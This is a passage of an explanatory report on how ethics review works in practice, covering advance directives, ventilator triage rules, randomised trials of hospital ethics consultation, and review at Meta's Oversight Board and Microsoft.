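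A directive may also be too vague to use. *Do Advance Directives Provide Instructions That Direct Care?* (Teno, Licks and colleagues, 1997) examined 688 directives from seriously ill patients in five US hospitals. Only 36 contained specific instructions about life-sustaining treatment, and only 22 of those called for forgoing it in the patient's current situation. Most of the others named a representative or used standard living-will wording, such as refusing treatment if there is no hope of recovery. Doctors then have to decide whether any hope remains, which is often what people disagree about.

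Even a short and clear instruction can mislead. *An Unconscious Patient with a DNR Tattoo* (Holt, Sarmento and colleagues, 2017) describes a 70-year-old man who arrived at a Miami emergency department with "Do Not Resuscitate" and what looked like his signature tattooed on his chest. The doctors first decided not to rely on the tattoo, because they didn't want to take an irreversible step while uncertain. They gave him fluids, antibiotics and help with breathing, and called the ethics consultants, who advised honouring the tattoo. Staff later found his official DNR form, which agreed with it. *DNR Tattoos* (Cooper and Aronowitz, 2012) had described a man with "D.N.R." tattooed on his chest who did want resuscitation and had got the tattoo after losing a bet.

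Because the ethics consultation couldn't be instant, the Miami doctors also used treatments they could stop later to allow more time for it. This works when a patient is deteriorating over hours. After the heart has stopped, the only way to gain time is the resuscitation that the patient may have refused.

Advance decisions can also go out of date because people change their minds or circumstances change. For example, a patient may have refused resuscitation while imagining a slow death on a ward, but a cardiac arrest under anaesthesia often has a cause that the anaesthetist can quickly reverse. Professional bodies of US surgeons and anaesthetists therefore advise doctors to discuss a do-not-resuscitate order again before an operation, instead of automatically keeping or suspending it.

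Finally, someone may contest a valid directive. Medical Ethics Advisor (2025) describes a case in which a patient's healthcare agent, the person appointed to speak for the patient, wanted to override the preferences in the directive. Staff requested an ethics consultation fairly late, after discussions with the agent. The directive made the patient's preferences available in time but didn't guarantee that people would follow them.

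### Rules for scarce ventilators

Resuscitation orders concern what one patient wants. In a severe epidemic, a hospital may have to choose which of several patients gets a ventilator, and may have to do so several times in a night. Triage protocols set the criteria for these choices in advance.

The *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) of the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law separate treating adult patients from deciding who gets a ventilator. The doctor treating the patient supplies clinical data, and a triage officer or committee with no part in the patient's care makes the decision, so doctors don't have to weigh their own patients against others. The officer first rules out patients who would almost certainly die soon even with a ventilator. The rest get a priority based on the SOFA score, which rates the failure of each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. If several patients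 share the highest priority, a random draw decides. The officer reassesses patients after 48 and 120 hours and can take the ventilator away from those who aren't improving enough.

A person still does the ethical review, but the task force has already done most of the ethical work. It had years to debate whether saving the most lives should be the goal and whether age should count. The triage officer mainly has to apply its answers, which is feasible in the middle of the night.

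The weakness is that any unfairness in the criteria then affects every case. One of the six SOFA components measures consciousness with a scale that depends partly on speech and movement. Someone who has never been able to speak because of cerebral palsy can get a worse score without being any closer to death. Disability groups also objected that people who rely on their own ventilators could lose them under New York's guidelines if they were admitted to hospital during a shortage. The task force had considered exempting these people, but thought this would favour them over everyone else who needed a ventilator to survive.

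The score is also a poor predictor of death, at least for COVID-19. *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score* (Raschke, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 675 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia who needed a ventilator. In pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the score ranked the two correctly 59% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and age alone achieved 66%. A triage officer who followed the protocol perfectly could therefore have saved few more lives than a lottery would have.

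Because the criteria are written down, people can at least challenge them before a crisis. Alabama's 2010 plan described people with severe intellectual disability or advanced dementia as possibly poor candidates for a ventilator. Disability advocates complained to the federal civil rights office in March 2020, and the state dropped the plan within weeks, apparently before any hospital used it to refuse someone a ventilator. The same judgement would have been much harder to detect if a doctor had made it alone at the bedside.

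## Whether ethics advice is followed and what it changes

In the few hospitals that have checked, doctors followed nearly all the ethics advice they received. It is much less clear how often the advice changed their plans, because ethics consultants often agree with what the treating team already wants to do. Four randomised trials have compared offering a consultation with usual care. Three found shorter stays in intensive care, two of them by looking only at patients who died. All four have serious weaknesses, and researchers disagree about whether a shorter stay is a good result.

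### What counts as following the advice

Under the AMA's guidance, nobody has to accept an ethics recommendation. According to its 1997 background report, most consultations are optional and advisory, and the American Hospital Association strongly urges hospitals to keep recommendations advisory. Doctors who follow the advice therefore do so by choice. Uptake would be a useful measure for that reason, but it isn't always clear what following the advice involves.

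According to the national survey by Fox and colleagues, US ethics services offer a range of acceptable courses about as often as they name a single best one. If an ethicist lists three acceptable options and the team picks one, the team has followed the advice, but most reasonable teams would have picked one of the three without the advice.

Many other consultations end without a recommendation. Schmitz and colleagues found that the Aachen ethicists made a recommendation in 131 of the 236 cases with a recorded outcome, and only when someone asked for one. About 90% of formal consultations ended with a recommendation, compared with 17% of the meetings that ethicists held with relatives to help people reach their own agreement. When the parties settle the matter themselves, there is no advice to follow. In more than 11 years, the parties never made an ethically unsupportable choice that required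 the ethicists to step in. Either people rarely choose badly when an ethicist is present, or the ethicist steers them away from bad options before they decide.

What counts as following a recommendation also depends on its content. Doctors may be advised on what to do, such as withholding further resuscitation measures, or only on how to reach a decision, such as phoning a patient's absent child to ask about her preferences. A team that makes the call has fully followed the advice, whatever it then decides.

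### How often people follow it

Bell and colleagues' review of 48 studies includes most of the direct measurements of whether staff follow ethics advice. Researchers examined 20 consecutive cases from 1990 to 1992 at a New York teaching hospital. Staff followed the recommendations in 19 cases, though in some they acted late. In the other case, the patient died before the consultation was complete.

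A large German general hospital held 259 ethics consultations between 2006 and 2015. Staff carried out between 89.7% and 100% of the final recommendations, depending on the type of ward. At an American university hospital in the 1980s, consultants recommended a do-not-resuscitate order in 13 cases, and doctors wrote one in 12 of them.

These high figures come from single hospitals, and a hospital that studies its ethics service probably has a better one than most. High uptake also doesn't mean that staff think highly of the service. When Cederquist and colleagues surveyed staff in San Diego, doctors who had requested a consultation rated its effectiveness at a median of 71 out of 100, and nurses rated it at 61.

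In one study, doctors seem to have followed ethics advice much less often. *Unilateral do-not-attempt-resuscitation orders and ethics consultation* (1999) covers 31 cases at a large American hospital in which doctors considered withholding resuscitation without the consent of the patient or family. The ethics consultants supported the doctors in 25 cases, but the doctors wrote an order without consent in only seven of these.

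In the other 18 cases, the consultants had agreed that the doctors could act alone, but most of the doctors probably no longer needed to, because meetings organised by the ethics service resolved 17 of the disputes. The lack of a written order therefore doesn't show that the doctors ignored the advice. Judging the service by the number of written orders would make it look ineffective when it may have done its job well.

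### Why uptake doesn't show influence

Uptake can be high even when consultants mostly endorse what the team already intended. If doctors follow 95 out of 100 recommendations, but 70 of the 100 endorse the existing plan, consultation changes the plan in at most 30 cases. If all five refusals are among those 30, it changes 25 plans, and uptake where the advice differs from the plan is 25 out of 30, or 83%. This rate is more informative, but calculating it requires a record of the team's plan before the consultation, and the published uptake figures don't include one.

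Several studies suggest that ethics consultants often endorse the clinical team's existing approach. In a series of 104 consultations at a community teaching hospital in the late 1980s, which Bell and colleagues include, the consultant suggested changing or stopping an existing order in only 48. In a survey of 115 professionals involved in consultations at a Midwestern hospital system, 32% said the consultation had changed the patient's plan of care, while more than 80% felt it had validated the team's approach.

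In interviews, Norwegian doctors said their reasons for going to ethics committees included getting moral backing for decisions they had already made. In a later Norwegian survey, 21 of 52 respondents disagreed that the consultation had changed their opinion, though nearly all described the experience as positive.

The best evidence of influence in this group comes from 44 consultations in San Antonio, Texas, in 1984 and 1985. The doctors who requested them said that 18 had changed the patient's treatment considerably, 16 had changed it slightly and 10 hadn't changed it at all. Researchers also checked the medical records. Most changes involved withholding life support the doctors had planned to give, but in seven cases the consultants persuaded doctors to give life support they hadn't planned to use. Because the changes went in both directions, the consultants can't simply have been endorsing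 the doctors' plans.

These consultations took place 40 years ago, when few hospitals had ethics committees. Doctors today have probably learned much of what an ethicist would tell them, which may be one reason for the lower figure in the Midwest. The two studies also asked different questions, and a doctor may count a slight change in treatment that wouldn't amount to a new plan of care.

Endorsing a good plan has some value. In San Antonio, 41 of the 44 consultations made doctors more confident in their final plan, and a confident team may explain the decision better to the family. But a consultation does harm if it makes doctors more confident in a bad plan, and researchers can't distinguish the two cases by measuring uptake and confidence.

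### Four randomised trials

Randomized trials of ethics consultation are one way to run the removal test for symbolic review. Schildmann, Nadolny and colleagues (2019) searched for such trials up to September 2018 and found four, all in intensive care. Their paper, *Ethical case interventions for adult patients*, is a Cochrane review, which means it had to meet strict standards for assessing medical evidence.

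Lawrence Schneiderman, a physician at the University of California San Diego, led two of the trials, published in 2000 and 2003. He also co-authored the third, *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, 2013). *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2014) is the fourth trial and comes from Taiwan.

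| Trial | Patients | How patients entered the trial | Died in hospital, consultation vs usual care | Intensive-care days with consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneiderman, 2000 | 70 | Nurses identified a conflict over values | 60% vs 60% | 9 fewer, among those who died |
| Schneiderman, 2003 | 551 | Nurses identified a conflict over values | 63% vs 58% | 1.44 fewer, among those who died |
| Andereck | 384 | At least five days in intensive care | 32% vs 25% | No difference, among those who died |
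| Chen | 62 | A doctor or nurse requested a consultation | 79% vs 72% | 13 fewer, among all patients |

Schneiderman's first trial took place in the medical and children's intensive-care units of one university medical centre. Nurses looked for patients whose treatment had led to a conflict over values, and the researchers randomly chose which of them to offer a consultation. Twenty-one patients died in each group. Those in the consultation group had spent nine fewer days in intensive care and nearly eight fewer on a ventilator. These differences are large, but the comparison includes only the 42 patients who died.

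The second trial used the same approach in seven US hospitals between 2000 and 2002. A typical conflict was over whether to continue aggressive treatment or keep the patient comfortable. The consultation began within 24 hours of the nurse's request. Among patients who died, those in the consultation group spent an average of 8.66 days in hospital, compared with 11.62 for the others. The consultation group also spent 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator, according to Nanavaty in *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*. The two groups did not clearly differ in how long they received artificial nutrition and hydration.

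The effect on intensive-care days was therefore much smaller than in the first trial, as often happens when researchers repeat a small study on a larger scale. It is also statistically fragile. Schneiderman's team calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if consultation had no effect. But Schildmann and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval from 3.38 fewer days to 0.50 more, which includes zero. Different statistical methods can give different answers when, as here, a few patients stay for a very long time.

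About 87% of the staff, patients and representatives interviewed in the second trial agreed that the consultation had been helpful. Roughly 29% of relatives and 27% of staff found it stressful. These ratings have no comparison group, because only people who had a consultation could rate it.

### The Taiwanese trial

Chen and colleagues ran their trial in three surgical intensive-care units in Taipei between December 2009 and April 2012. When a doctor or nurse requested a consultation, the researchers randomly assigned the patient to an ethics consultant or to usual care, which could include family meetings and social workers. This is the only one of the four trials that relied on staff requesting a consultation, so it is the closest to what most hospitals do.

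The main result was that 28 of 33 patients' cases (85%) in the consultation group ended in consensus about the goal of care, compared with 7 of 29 (24%) in the usual-care group. But the researchers defined consensus differently for the two groups. With usual care, it meant that the family and the medical team agreed on a goal, while with consultation it meant that someone followed any one of the acceptable options the consultant had suggested.

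The 85% therefore measures uptake, and does so leniently, because a family that gave in to the doctors on one of the consultant's options could still have counted as part of a consensus. The researchers asked only the medical staff whether there was a consensus. The staff knew which patients had seen an ethicist, but not that the researchers would use consensus to judge the consultations. The gap of 61 percentage points is so large that different definitions may not explain all of it, but they make its true size impossible to judge.

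Another problem with the length-of-stay figures is that most of the difference between the groups seems to have arisen before the ethical conflict began, when no consultation could have affected it. The median hospital stay was 25 days with consultation and 70 days with usual care, a gap of 45 days. Counted from the start of the conflict, the medians were 7 and 21 days, a gap of only 14. Medians don't subtract exactly, so this comparison is rough. In such a small trial, the usual-care group may by chance have included more patients who had already been in hospital for a long time.

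The 14-day difference after the conflict began is more relevant and still large. It also covers all the patients, including those who died, which is an advantage over the American trials. But patients who have already been in hospital for months may have medical reasons for taking longer to leave, so the imbalance could have affected this figure as well.

### Sending an ethicist before anyone asks

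Andereck and colleagues tested proactive consultation. Between 2007 and 2010, they enrolled patients who had spent at least five days in intensive care at a San Francisco hospital and randomly assigned 174 of them to an ethicist. The ethicist visited the patient and family, asked about their values and wishes, looked for actual or potential ethical problems, and followed the patient until discharge. If a dispute escalated, the ethicist could call a formal committee meeting.

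Having an ethicist made no measurable difference to treatment. Among patients who died, those with an ethicist spent 23 days in hospital and those without spent 21. Both groups spent 11 days in intensive care. Time on a ventilator was 14.6 days with an ethicist and 13.7 without, and care cost about $167,000 with an ethicist and $165,000 without. Chance could easily explain all of these differences.

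Different triggers for consultation may explain the contrast with Schneiderman's trials. Schildmann and colleagues classify all three American trials as proactive, but in Schneiderman's, a nurse had to spot a conflict first. In San Francisco, consultations happened on a schedule, whether or not anyone had spotted a conflict. Many of the patients presumably had no ethical problem, and including them would dilute any effect. If consultation shortened stays by three days, but only for the third of patients with a conflict, the average difference would be one day, which could easily go undetected in a comparison of 108 deaths.

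This trial doesn't settle whether relying on voluntary requests leaves errors that everyone shares undetected. To answer that, the researchers would need to report how many problems the ethicist found that the treating team had missed, and whether the team then changed its plan. Length of stay is a poor substitute because correcting a shared error could lengthen treatment as easily as shorten it.

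An older study of 99 patients who had been on a ventilator for more than 96 hours between 1992 and 1994 had more encouraging results. According to Bell and colleagues, patients whose teams had proactive consultation had more recorded decisions about resuscitation and about withholding or withdrawing treatment. *Ethics consults the talking cure*, a commentary on this research, says the consultants helped people communicate, mediated among staff and clarified the issues, and that no ethicist dropped in to tell everyone what was right. Schildmann and colleagues left the study out of their review because its design did not meet their criteria. The study mainly shows that someone who keeps asking about decisions can get more of them made and written down, which would be useful in many hospitals but isn't evidence that the decisions were better.

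Routine involvement may also make consulting an ethicist less threatening. At one US hospital, an ethicist sees every patient within 72 hours of the start of ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of the heart or lungs. Doctors there told researchers that without this rule, they would call an ethicist only once a conflict had become intractable. Nurses and junior doctors said that calling an ethicist no longer looked like admitting failure or reporting a colleague. The study had no comparison group, but the benefit staff described addresses one reason staff elsewhere give for not asking for ethics advice.

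### The problem with counting only patients who died

All three American trials measured treatment only among patients who died in hospital. This weakens the main advantage of randomisation, which is that the two groups are similar at the start. Consultation may affect who dies in hospital, so the patients who died in one group may differ from those who died in the other.

Suppose each group has 100 patients. With usual care, 50 of them die, after an average of 12 days. With consultation, the same 50 die after exactly the same time, but 10 others, who would otherwise have survived, die after three days because their families agree to stop treatment. The average stay among the 60 who died is then

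(50 × 12 + 10 × 3) / 60 = 10.5 days

The trial would show that consultation shortened stays by 1.5 days, even though nobody who would have died anyway left intensive care even a day earlier. The bias can also run the other way. If a consultation allows a patient to go home to die, that patient counts as having survived to discharge and is excluded from the comparison.

In the 2003 trial, extra deaths in the consultation group could explain about a quarter of the reported 2.95-day difference in length of stay. In that group, 173 of 276 patients died, compared with 156 of 270 with usual care. At the usual-care rate, about 160 patients in the consultation group would have died, so there were roughly 13 extra deaths. The estimate assumes that these 13 patients stayed only two days each and the other 160 stayed the usual-care average of 11.62 days. The average for all 173 would then be about 10.9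 days, which is 0.7 days less than with usual care.

Extra deaths alone therefore probably don't account for the result. But the calculation assumes that consultation only added deaths. If it also kept some long-staying patients alive or sent them home, the bias could be larger, and the published totals aren't enough to rule this out. The difference in death rates may also be due to chance.

Combining all four trials, Schildmann and colleagues estimate that the risk of death was 10% higher with consultation (95% confidence interval from 1% lower to 23% higher). Even if the increase is real, it isn't necessarily a harm. Consultations in intensive care are often about whether to stop treatment, and some patients would rather die than continue it.

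A better analysis would count days of treatment for every patient from random assignment. It could also report deaths, so that readers can see whether shorter treatment came with more deaths.

### Patients who switch groups

Hospitals can't ethically deny a family in crisis an ethics consultation, so some patients in the usual-care group get one anyway. Some patients assigned to a consultation refuse it. Researchers usually keep these patients in their original groups for the analysis, because those who switch are unlikely to be typical. For example, doctors may insist on an ethicist for their most difficult cases.

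Keeping patients in their original groups is the right choice, but it makes the effect of consultation look smaller. Suppose a consultation shortens a stay by five days. If 80% of the consultation group and 20% of the usual-care group have one, the average stays differ by 60% of five days, or three days. In Taipei, two of the 33 patients in the consultation group had no consultation, and four of the 29 in the usual-care group had one. The consultation rates therefore differed by about 80 percentage points, so the difference in outcomes would be about 80% of the true effect, assuming that the effect was the same for everyone.

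Spillover between patients is harder to measure. The Taipei trial assigned individual patients within the same three units, so staff could treat patients from both groups. A doctor who learned from an ethicist how to run a difficult family meeting could then use the same method with a usual-care patient. Randomly assigning whole hospitals or units would largely avoid this, but would need far more patients.

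Switching and spillover usually hide an effect, while counting only deaths can make one appear where there is none. Because these weaknesses can bias the results in different directions, nobody can correct for them by assuming that every effect is smaller than reported.

### What the reviews conclude

Schildmann and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for every outcome they assessed. They asked whether consultation reduces decisional conflict (people's uncertainty about a choice) and moral distress, involves patients more in decisions, or improves their quality of life. None of the trials measured these outcomes directly. The closest measure was the consensus figure from Taipei.

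The trials used 41 other outcome measures among them, which makes it more likely that at least one would look favourable by chance. The San Francisco researchers had registered three outcomes in advance but measured 11. The method of generating random assignments was reported only for the 2003 trial, and both that trial and the San Francisco one had fewer patients than planned. Schildmann and colleagues give the total as 1,165 patients, but the samples of the four trials add up to about 1,070.

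Other reviewers are more optimistic. *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units*, a review of other reviews, cites one that found intensive care stays were 1.21 days shorter with ethics consultation. It describes this evidence as moderate to high in quality. Since so few trials exist, this figure presumably depends on much the same data, and the reviewers disagree mostly about how severely to judge the trials' flaws.

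The same paper cites another review, which combined ethics consultation with other ways of helping relatives make decisions. In that review, intensive care stays were 2.11 days shorter among patients who died, but there was no effect across all patients. This pattern would appear if part of the benefit came from counting only patients who died, but also if consultation shortened futile treatment for the dying and did nothing for everyone else.

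Few new trials seem to have followed. *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients*, a 2026 meta-analysis, still includes the seven-hospital trial from 2003 and the San Francisco trial, and classifies both as palliative care consultations. If ethicists and palliative care specialists do overlapping work, a trial of one against "usual care" will show a smaller effect in a hospital that already has the other.

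The new study from Kaohsiung has far more patients than any of the trials, but no comparison group without consultation. Lin and colleagues report that among neurological patients, the average time on a ventilator fell from 22 days in 2013 and 2014 to 15 days in 2018 to 2020, and the time from consultation to the withdrawal of treatment fell from 5.0 days to 2.6. The consultations may have made staff better at handling these cases. But Taiwan had also changed its law on withdrawing treatment in 2013, and doctors and families across the country were presumably getting used to the new rules.

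The case that consultation changes treatment in intensive care is therefore plausible but unproven, and it is stronger when someone has already identified a conflict. Outside intensive care, there are no randomised trials, and most of the evidence comes from asking staff what they thought. Of the 48 studies Bell and colleagues found, 29 focused mainly on healthcare professionals, and only one focused on relatives or other substitute decision-makers.

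### Is less treatment a sign of success?

Schneiderman and colleagues called life-sustaining treatment "nonbeneficial" if the patient died before leaving hospital, reasoning that it had failed to achieve a fundamental goal of medicine. The measure is practical because hospitals record days of treatment for every patient, and researchers can count them without asking anyone's opinion. It also reflects a real worry that patients spend their last weeks attached to machines because nobody will make a decision. Critical care societies recommend ethics consultation partly to prevent inappropriate treatment.

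The main objection is that the label depends on hindsight. If ten patients each have a 40% chance of survival and all want treatment, about six will die. The treatment was equally reasonable for all ten, but under this definition it was nonbeneficial for the six who died. Schildmann and colleagues add that even in retrospect, some treatment before death was probably beneficial, in the sense that the patient wanted it.

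In Kaohsiung, the consultation team lets families choose when to withdraw treatment, so that relatives can come to say goodbye. Two extra days on a ventilator may be a good result of consultation for one family and a sign of failure for another. The fall in the time between consultation and withdrawal is therefore hard to interpret, even if the consultations caused it.

Counting shorter treatment as success also means that the seven San Antonio consultations that persuaded doctors to provide life support count as failures, even though some of them may have prevented a patient from dying against their wishes.

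Cost is even more contentious. Some researchers think hospitals should know the economic effects of a service they pay for. Others warn that ethicists must never become a way of cutting costs, because patients and families would then have good reason to distrust them. The trials so far provide little evidence that the service reduces costs. In the two that compared treatment costs among patients who died, the combined difference was close to zero.

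Satisfaction is the most common alternative, but Chen and colleagues point out that a doctor may be satisfied simply because the ethicist agreed with them, while a family may be unhappy with an excellent consultation that went against their wishes. This is a fair warning, but in the 2003 trial, seven of the 13 patients' representatives who disagreed with the recommendation would still ask for a consultation again.

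Staff also tend to be more satisfied than families. In the New York study with near-perfect uptake, 96% of physicians thought the consultation had been of some help, compared with 65% of patients and relatives. In San Francisco, 75% of patients and representatives were satisfied with care with an ethicist, compared with 84% without one, while staff satisfaction was slightly higher with an ethicist. Neither difference was statistically significant. But Schildmann and colleagues raise the possibility that a service run by the hospital leans towards pleasing the hospital's staff, and a study that surveys only staff would not detect this.

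Chen and colleagues prefer consensus as a measure, because resolving conflict is one of the stated goals of consultation. It suits the disputes people bring to an ethicist better than length of stay does. But people can agree on the wrong thing, especially when the patient is unconscious and can't object. A consultant who wore down the weaker party would also score well. An earlier group of researchers proposed measuring "ethicality" directly, meaning whether the decision was ethically right, but according to Chen and colleagues, nobody had produced an instrument for doing so by 2014.

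The most promising measure is whether patients received the treatment they wanted. Bell and colleagues argue that an outcome is easier to defend if it fits the patient's enduring values, or if it avoids harms that neither patients nor clinicians want, such as pain. Schildmann and colleagues suggest combining data on end-of-life care with patients' documented wishes, as researchers studying end-of-life conversations have already done. This would count both patients who avoided unwanted treatment and patients who received treatment they wanted but doctors had planned to withhold.

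It would work only for patients whose wishes someone knows. Of the 1,150 patients in Kaohsiung, about 4% had an advance directive and 22% had expressed wishes about end-of-life care. For most of the others, judging whether the consultation led to the right decision would depend on the relatives and doctors who took part in it.

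## Review boards at technology companies

Hospital ethics consultants advise on one patient at a time, usually while a decision is still open. Review boards at technology companies mostly judge a product before release, a policy that covers millions of people, or a small sample of decisions the company has already made, and almost never an action in progress. Three have a public record long enough to compare. The Oversight Board reviews content decisions at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Microsoft internally reviews what it calls sensitive uses of AI. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board until most of its members resigned in 2022.

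### How cases reach Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board is a group of outside experts, including academics and former journalists, that began work in 2020. Meta pays for it through a trust and can't take the money back. According to the Board's website, users must go through Meta's own appeals process before asking the Board to restore a post or take one down. Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear.

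The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, or about one a minute, according to its *2024 Annual Report*, published in August 2025. Meta referred eight of them and users sent the rest. The pattern is reversed in hospitals, where staff make most requests and patients rarely do.

The Board issued 65 decisions that year, one for every 8,600 appeals, so almost nobody who appealed got a ruling. The ratio somewhat overstates how much goes unheard, because some decisions cover several posts and many appeals presumably raise the same issue.

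*Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, a page on the Board's website, describes three kinds of decision. The Board issues standard decisions after an in-depth review, expedited decisions in urgent situations, and summary decisions when Meta changes its mind about a post after the Board selects the case. In 2024, 32 decisions were standard, 31 were summary and two were expedited.

In nearly half of the Board's decisions, Meta reversed itself after the Board had merely picked the case. For those posts, the Board probably passes the removal test, since Meta had already rejected the users' appeals and had no other obvious reason to look again. The reversals also suggest that many of Meta's mistakes are easy to spot on a careful look, which nobody on the Board gives most appeals. The 31 cases can't show how common such mistakes are, because the Board doesn't choose cases at random.

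### How long the Board takes

Meta's Oversight Board aims to decide standard cases in 90 days. Expedited decisions take between 48 hours and 30 days, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster*. To save time, a panel decides these cases instead of the whole Board, and it doesn't consider public comments. Neither timetable includes the time a user has already spent on Meta's own appeals.

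The Oversight Board's first expedited cases concerned two videos from the war between Israel and Hamas. One showed dead and injured people at Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza, and the other showed a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. Meta had removed both. The Board announced the cases on 7 December 2023 and ruled on 19 December that the removals were wrong. By then, Meta had restored both videos behind warning screens.

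Twelve days is fast for a panel that has to deliberate and publish its reasons, but by then the events in the videos were more than a month old. The Board has also used this procedure sparingly. It issued only two expedited decisions in 2024, both about the crisis after Venezuela's presidential election.

How much a delay matters depends on the post. Meta can restore a deleted post however late the review comes. But an announcement of a Saturday march is useless if it is restored on Sunday, and removing a false video about a candidate after people have voted doesn't undo the damage.

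In October 2026, the Oversight Board's co-chairs criticised Meta for wrongly acting against the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, ahead of the midterm elections. They also criticised it for wrongly restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during an election. The co-chairs asked why No Kings wasn't in cross-check, a Meta programme that can guarantee important civic accounts a human review before the company acts against them. They thought the restrictions on Lula's accounts should have gone to expert reviewers inside Meta.

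Under these remedies, a person at Meta reviews the decision before it takes effect, and neither involves a faster ruling from the Board. The co-chairs seem to accept that an outside board can't act quickly enough in such cases. Even Meta's special channel for reports from charities and human rights groups is slow by comparison. In the second quarter of 2024, Meta resolved 81% of these reports within five days, up from 69% two years earlier, although it was receiving four times as much content.

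The Board has also begun to review Meta's decisions to disable whole accounts. In June 2026, it said that one ban raised "serious questions" about due process, as MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports. In December, it took up the case of a disabled Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name. In these cases too, the Board reviews the decision after the user has lost the account.

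### Binding rulings and optional recommendations

Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a post unless doing so could break the law. Where feasible, it also applies the ruling to identical posts in a similar context, according to Meta's FAQ. Meta can decline the Board's policy recommendations, but it must respond to each one publicly within 60 days.

In September 2026, for example, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to take down two deepfakes, one of a local politician in Scotland and the other of a Muslim campaigner (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). Meta has to obey the order, but it can reject all nine recommendations that the Board also issued.

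Uptake of the rulings is therefore close to complete by design. For recommendations, the annual report gives the position in August 2025:

| Status of recommendation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence shows Meta carried it out | 60 | 19% |
| Published evidence shows Meta carried out part of it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already did, without published evidence | 47 | 15% |
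| Meta declined it | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

The Board reports that Meta has implemented, is working on, or says it already does 74% of the Board's 317 recommendations. (The rows add up to 315, which gives a slightly higher share.) But Meta has demonstrably carried out only 19%, or 34% including partial implementation. The few hospitals that checked whether doctors followed ethics advice reported rates of around 90% or more. The comparison is a little unfair to Meta, since a doctor can follow some ethics advice by making a phone call, while Meta may have to rebuild software that billions of people use.

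By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations, according to the *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), but a response can be a refusal. Social Media Today reports that Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations. That is so close to the Board's headline figure that it probably also includes work still in progress.

Some recommendations that Meta adopted have had large effects. Users who break certain rules for the first time can now avoid a penalty by completing a short educational exercise. In three months from January 2025, nearly 3 million people started the exercise and more than 80% finished it, so roughly 2.4 million avoided a penalty. At 65 decisions a year, the Board would need about 37,000 years to rule on that many cases one by one. However, the idea came from an opinion the Board published in early 2022, almost three years before Meta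 launched the exercise.

Another recommendation concerned "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr". When people used it for anyone on Meta's list of dangerous people, it led to more removals than any other word. After Meta relaxed the rule in 2024, the number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and events in the Middle East could also have changed how often people used the word.

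### Changes Meta made without asking

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its partnership with fact-checkers in the United States and loosen several of its rules on what people may post. It replaced fact-checks with Community Notes, in which users add context to each other's posts. Meta didn't consult the Oversight Board about these changes, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*. They were probably the most important changes to Meta's content policies since the Board began work.

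Meta later asked the Board the narrower question of which countries to leave out when it expanded Community Notes abroad. In a 15,000-word opinion in March 2026, the Board advised caution in countries with repressive governments, high-risk elections, continuing conflicts or large disinformation networks. Meta said in its response, *Community Notes PAO*, that it already tracked many of these factors.

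In September 2026, Meta announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* reports that the International Fact-Checking Network accused Meta of disregarding the Oversight Board's advice. The Board itself was less critical, saying that Meta was following its advice to test carefully before expanding, but that the risks it had warned about existed in some of the chosen countries. It was still waiting for a report on how Meta would decide where to launch.

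Users can't see the notes during the tests, and Meta hasn't yet ended fact-checking in these countries, so it is too early to say that the company rejected the advice. The Board had enough time in this case because a launch in another country takes months to prepare. Meta could presumably have waited for advice just as easily before making the larger decision to stop fact-checking in the United States, but it never asked, so the Board's speed made no difference.

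### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft's reviewers are its own employees. Staff must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI when they work on a sensitive use, as Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a use is sensitive if the technology could foreseeably do any of the following, including through misuse:

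- affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, such as a system that decides who gets priority for healthcare
- cause serious physical or psychological injury, such as a faulty safety alarm in a factory
- restrict human rights, such as cameras in public spaces that could discourage people from protesting

Microsoft's review team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. Over 450 came between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or similar autonomous software. Nearly 30% were systems that Microsoft was building for a particular customer, often in healthcare or finance. Reviewers can learn more in those cases about who will use the system and on whom, which they have to guess for a general product.

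Some reviews have led Microsoft to turn projects down. In 2019, its president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to supply facial recognition to a Californian police force that wanted to scan the face of anyone its officers stopped. In 2023, the company said it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

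Microsoft has also restricted products it continues to sell. In 2022, it announced that it would withdraw features that supposedly inferred people's emotions, gender or age from their faces, and require customers to apply for access to facial recognition. It had already limited access to software that can imitate a real person's voice. The sensitive uses team may not have been solely responsible for these restrictions, because the company was rewriting its general AI rules at the same time.

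The number of submissions is a poor measure of the team's influence because it doesn't show how many projects the reviewers stopped or changed, or how long the reviews took.

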